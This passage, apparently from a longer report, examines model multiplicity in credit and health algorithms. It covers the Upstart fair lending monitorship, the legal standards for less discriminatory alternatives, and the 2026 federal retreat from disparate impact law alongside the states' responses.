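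The researchers used partly synthetic records based on patients at a large hospital, which had to decide whom to enrol in a programme for people with serious health needs. A patient qualified by having at least one, two or three chronic illnesses in the following year, depending on the simulation. Each simulation had 1,000 patients, and the patients the model scored highest got the places. The researchers generated models in four ways and kept those whose validation loss (a measure of prediction error) was within 0.01 of the best.

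When 32% of patients were qualified and there were places for 25%, training neural networks on different resamples of the data produced 997 models, each of which selected a different set of patients. Perturbing a network's weights produced 999 models but only 54 different selections. A large number of good models is therefore weaker evidence that a much fairer one exists, since hundreds of them may choose the same people.

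Jain and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio any of the four methods reached was 1.12, whereas an ideal selection with the same share of qualified patients had a ratio of 0.86. Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of qualified patients did not get a place under any of the models.

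However, the comparison is harsh because the ideal selection takes the patients who turn out to have the most illnesses, whom no model could identify perfectly in advance. The gap therefore reflects the limits of prediction as well as those of the search, and none of the four methods was designed to reduce the ratio. The gap also varied. It was small when there were places for half the patients, and 32% still qualified, with an ideal ratio of 1.21 and a best result of 1.25 from any method.

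### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart provides the most detailed public evidence from a working lending model. Its platform prices and approves consumer loans for several banks, partly on the basis of applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that lenders' use of such data could disadvantage graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this. In December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its model as an independent monitor. (Two of the authors of the 2024 article on the duty to search advised one of the parties.)

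The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes the search. The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's approval rate was less than 90% of the comparison group's and the difference was statistically significant. The disparity for Black applicants met both conditions. The monitor then used optimisation software to explore many combinations of Upstart's existing input variables, tuned the model's hyperparameters, retrained it, and measured the accuracy and disparities of each version. The monitor would not recommend a version that created a new, sizeable disparity for another group.

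The search found a model that had a smaller disparity for Black applicants and would probably have been viable. Upstart had already replaced the baseline model, so the monitor recommended its search method instead of that model. A firm searching its own models should need far less time than the monitor's 21 months, because the monitor had to work around elaborate safeguards for confidential data.

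The parties disagreed mainly about the performance margin. Upstart judged its model by an error score that combined the risks of default and early repayment, with lower scores being better. The score, averaged over five test portions of the data, had a standard error of 10 points. On similar new data, the average would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time and within 20 points about 95% of the time. The monitor proposed to accept a fairer model if its average score was within 10 points of the baseline's. It thought a 20-point margin would be harder to defend because the fairer model's score was also uncertain.

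Upstart preferred to compare the two models on the same borrowers and test whether the difference was real. Suppose an alternative scores 5 points worse on every one of 15 test portions. It is almost certainly less accurate, even if both models' scores swing by 20 points from one portion to the next. Upstart's test is the better one for deciding which model is more accurate, but the monitor was asking whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business. The standard error is an awkward answer to that question as well. With 15 test portions instead of five, the monitor's margin would have shrunk to about 5 points, though Upstart's business needs would have been the same. (The monitor says that its choice among the alternatives would not have changed.)

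A further experiment better supports the monitor's position. A baseline model and a fairer alternative were trained on loans from before December 2018. On other borrowers from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On borrowers from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five portions of the data. But the experiment used a simplified version of Upstart's model, and the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data from as late as 2021, which may have given the alternative an unfair advantage.

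Upstart refused to adopt the margin. According to the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart argued that the margin would reduce accuracy unacceptably, and that the company depended on capital from lenders and investors who are highly sensitive to accuracy. It accepted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 90% trigger for a search. It also developed its own search method, in which a second model detects disparities in the first and feeds back corrections. Upstart said that its stricter approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

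In the monitor's experience, fairer models often score worse than the baseline, because developers have optimised the baseline for that score. This is hard to reconcile with the view that an equally good alternative almost always exists, unless "equally good" allows for a margin. Relman Colfax warned that a firm insisting on exact equality would rarely, if ever, adopt a fairer model, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". After more than three years, Upstart and the monitor had not agreed on how much loss of accuracy was acceptable in a fairer model.

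## Rival legal views and the law at the end of 2026

US law has not settled how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be, the question that divided Upstart and its monitor. Some courts and agencies require the alternative to be "equally effective", while others accept one that is comparably effective.

### How effective must the alternative be?

Suppose the lender that uses Model A could switch to a Model D, which approves 53 of the 100 men and 49 of the 100 women. Of those 102 borrowers, 80 would repay and 22 would default. Model D is 79% accurate, one point worse than Model A, but it cuts the disparity from 20 percentage points to 4.

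If a court requires an equally effective alternative and reads "equally" literally, the lender can keep Model A. If the court accepts a comparably effective one, it has to decide whether one point of accuracy matters to the lender, and the woman whom Model A refused has a good chance of winning. But the lender may lose more than that one point suggests. If a default costs it twice what a repaid loan earns, switching models cuts its profit by a tenth, from the equivalent of 40 repaid loans (80 − 2 × 20) to 36 (80 − 2 × 22).

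Justice Sandra Day O'Connor proposed the stricter standard in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), writing that the cost of an alternative helps to determine whether it would be equally effective. Only three other justices joined that part of her opinion, but a majority adopted it a year later in *Wards Cove*. Congress rejected that approach in 1991, and Black and colleagues infer that an alternative need only be comparable and may cost the employer something. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because Congress restored the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, and O'Connor's *Watson* opinion predates that. Lower courts still differ. Some require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the Seventh Circuit has asked for "substantially equal validity" and the Eleventh for an alternative "comparably as effective".

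In housing, HUD rejected the stricter standard in 2013, saying that many housing practices are hard to quantify. That is a weak reason to reject it for credit models, because a lender can measure a model's accuracy to a fraction of a point. In 2020, under the first Trump administration, HUD issued a rule that required an alternative to be equally effective "without imposing materially greater costs". A federal court stayed that rule, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023.

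Federal agencies have sometimes expected firms to give up a little performance. In 2021 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, described an underwriting model with a factor that greatly reduced approvals of Black borrowers. It said a company would break the law by keeping the factor if the factor only marginally improved the prediction of risk. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had earlier taken action against the car-finance arms of Honda (2015) and Toyota (2016) for letting dealers add a markup to customers' interest rates. In each case it identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the company's revenue.

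Relman Colfax found that fairer models often score slightly worse than the baseline, so the choice of standard could decide many cases. This dispute would hardly matter if equally accurate models with small disparities were easy to find.

### Alternatives the employer never considered

Matthew Scherer, Allan King and Marko Mrkonich, in *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* (2019), also start from the fact that many models perform equally well, but conclude that an employer should be liable at step three only for an alternative that it "actually considered and rejected".

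There is a good case for this limit. Title VII makes an employer liable if it "refuses to adopt" an alternative, and an employer can hardly refuse a model it has never seen. Multiplicity also puts even careful employers at risk. If a fairer model almost always exists, a plaintiff with enough data and computing power could nearly always find one after the fact.

Black and colleagues reply that the rule rewards employers for not looking. An employer that trains one model and never measures its disparity has considered no alternative, so it is not liable under the rule. The rule also puts careful employers at risk because, as Laufer and colleagues warned, they will often have rejected a fairer model in good faith. The duty to search handles hindsight better because it excuses a firm for past conduct if its search was reasonable.

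The statutory wording is less of an obstacle than it seems. If a worker presents a suitable model during the lawsuit and the employer declines to use it, the employer has refused it in the ordinary sense of the word. Under that reading, the employer could have to change its model in future without being punished for failing to find the alternative earlier.

### Choosing a model for its effect on a group

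A more fundamental objection is that the search itself may be disparate treatment. If the lender switches from Model A to Model B because B approves more women, ten men lose loans they would have received under Model A, and the lender switched because of sex.

Two Supreme Court decisions support the objection. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because nearly everyone it would have promoted was white and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the successful candidates. An employer may discard results for this reason only if it has a strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. In 2023 the Court struck down the admissions policies of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, under which race was "a determinative tip" for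 some applicants.

Pauline Kim, who co-wrote the 2024 article, had answered the objection in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) by arguing that nobody is entitled to any particular one of several equally accurate models. The firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam they had good reason to think would count. A loan applicant has no such claim to be judged by Model A, and since Model B is just as accurate, he cannot say that the lender has rejected a better measure of his creditworthiness.

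The *Ricci* opinion supports her on timing. The Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before using any of them is in that position. If it instead scored this month's applicants with Model A, looked at who had been successful, and then rescored them with Model B, its position would be much closer to New Haven's.

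Black and colleagues also argue that the Harvard decision has little bearing on private firms, because the Court decided the case under the Constitution. This argument is incomplete because Harvard is itself private. The Court applied the constitutional standard to Harvard through Title VI, a civil rights statute for recipients of federal money, which the Court interprets in line with the Constitution. It could one day read Title VII the same way.

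Their other, stronger answer is that Harvard considered the race of individual applicants when deciding whom to admit, while a developer searching for an LDA compares models on past applicants and the chosen model evaluates new ones without their race as an input. The legal scholar Sonja Starr, whom Black and colleagues cite, distinguishes between pursuing a racial goal and using racial means, and argues that the Court has restricted only the means. Even conservative justices have accepted that a government may consider racial integration when choosing where to build a new school.

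The legal risk therefore depends on how a developer uses protected data. A model that takes an applicant's sex as an input, or applies a lower threshold to women, uses sex in the decision itself, which ECOA forbids. A developer who only tests finished models for disparity faces much less risk. Training a model to reduce disparities is harder to classify, because data on sex help to set the model's internal weights even though the finished model never receives an applicant's sex. Upstart's method, in which a second model feeds corrections back to the first, seems to work this way. Black and colleagues consider many search techniques clearly lawful and racial quotas clearly unlawful, but they accept that the legality of some newer techniques is unclear.

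Using protected data to test models differs little, technically, from using it to train them. A developer who trains 10,000 models and keeps the one with the smallest disparity has also used protected data to choose the weights, though less efficiently than by using it in training.

Kim's reply is also weaker when the models are not equally accurate. If the lender adopts Model D, a man who loses his loan can argue that the lender gave up accuracy, and a tenth of its profit, to help women. Advocates who want courts to accept comparably effective alternatives therefore face a stronger disparate treatment objection.

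### Why the federal government rejects the doctrine

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which NCLC says directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. His stated reason was that the doctrine all but forces businesses to consider race and balance their results to avoid liability, which extends the disparate treatment objection to all of disparate impact law.

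The CFPB applied the order to credit. On April 22, 2026, it issued a rule removing the "effects test" from Regulation B and declaring that ECOA does not recognise disparate impact liability, according to its web page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. It had never taken this position before. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the change, according to law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but the rule took effect on July 21.

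A coalition sued in federal court in Washington in May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes and answers the CFPB's reasons, mainly that the best reading of ECOA's text does not authorise disparate impact claims. The plaintiffs reply that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs*. But in *Griggs* the Court was explaining Title VII in its own words. In *Inclusive Communities* the Court relied on broader wording in the Fair Housing Act, which forbids a landlord to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such wording, so the CFPB has a serious argument about the text.

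The plaintiffs have better evidence from ECOA's history. A Senate report on the 1976 version of ECOA cited *Griggs*, and the Federal Reserve Board wrote the effects test into Regulation B the following year. In 1995 and 1997 members of Congress introduced bills to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination, but both failed. The CFPB replied that the statutory language made it unnecessary to consider ECOA's purpose.

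The CFPB also raised the constitutional concern that the doctrine encourages lenders to balance their results by race. Justice Antonin Scalia had warned in *Ricci* that the Court would eventually have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. The plaintiffs point out that the CFPB gave no example of racial balancing from the five decades in which the doctrine has applied to credit. They also point out that the Court said in *Inclusive Communities* that the doctrine's limits avoid serious constitutional problems.

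They add that credit is not zero-sum, because removing a needless barrier helps borrowers of every group. That is true when a lender drops a pointless requirement, but not when it switches from Model A to Model B, where ten women gain loans and ten men lose them. Kim's reply is better for model multiplicity.

Finally, the CFPB suggested that fear of liability might deter lenders from policies that would expand credit, but according to the complaint, it gave no examples. The Innovation Council, an industry group whose members include Upstart, had told the bureau that disparate impact law provided a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination".

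The new rule may also discourage voluntary searches. According to the plaintiffs, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce show that lenders fear the CFPB would treat efforts to reduce disparities as disparate treatment. The rule's wording gives them some reason to worry, because it still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals". A lender that chose its input features to approve more Black applicants would have to explain why its choice did not violate this prohibition.

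Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, have a commercial interest in the outcome. Both advise lenders on fair lending, and SolasAI also sells software for reducing bias in credit models. They say they have lost work as lenders respond to the rule. If so, many of their clients had been testing models because of the law.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce ECOA, has also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims. In employment, the EEOC's plan to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines threatens the closest thing to a federal duty to search.

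But no agency can repeal a statute, and how much private plaintiffs have lost depends on the field. Title VII itself contains the disparate impact doctrine, so workers can still sue under it and win at step three, and only Congress or the Supreme Court could change that.

Tenants and home buyers are nearly as secure. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court based disparate-impact liability on the Fair Housing Act itself, so their claims would survive the repeal of HUD's rule. Repeal might even help the argument for a duty to search, because the rule puts the burden of showing a less discriminatory alternative on plaintiffs.

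Borrowers have lost the most legal protection. Some courts had accepted disparate impact claims under ECOA largely because Regulation B endorsed them. Others, such as the Ninth Circuit in 1982, relied on the statute's history, so their reasoning does not depend on the regulation. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, whether that is the CFPB's new reading or the one in the old Regulation B.

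Even a borrower who persuades a court that the CFPB is wrong may not win damages. ECOA protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender sued over Model A could argue that it relied on the 2026 amendment.

On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged that amendment in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If either court sets the rule aside, the effects test could return to Regulation B, but the Supreme Court would still not have decided whether ECOA itself supports that test.

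### States that go further

Some states are moving in the opposite direction. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights law in housing, lending and employment, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*. California's legislature passed a bill that would let the state step up its enforcement in lending and housing, as Place (2026) reported the same month in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*. More enforcement would give lenders a reason to search for fairer models but would not itself require them to.

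New Jersey comes closest to requiring a search for less discriminatory algorithms. Its Division on Civil Rights adopted a disparate impact rule on December 15, 2025 that covers employment, housing and home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026, and *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) sets out the association's account. In housing and home lending, the business must prove that it had no less discriminatory way to reach its goal. A challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and need not show that the disparity is large or statistically significant.

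The association argues that the rule violates equal protection and conflicts with federal law. It contends that lenders' surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices that ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) reports that the association's lawyers call New Jersey's regime "the most expansive and aggressive" in the country. No judge had ruled when the association sued.

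The association also says that the rule reverses the burden of proof under federal law. It does reverse the burden in HUD's 2013 rule. But the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, had already put that burden on housing defendants first. It did so in *Mt. Holly*, a case against a New Jersey township.

If the association describes the rule correctly, a lender in New Jersey must prove that no less discriminatory model was available. Multiplicity makes that burden much heavier than the duty Black and colleagues propose, which a lender could meet with records of a reasonable search. If a less discriminatory model almost always exists, almost no lender could honestly prove that none was available, unless courts accept a thorough search as proof or ignore very small improvements.
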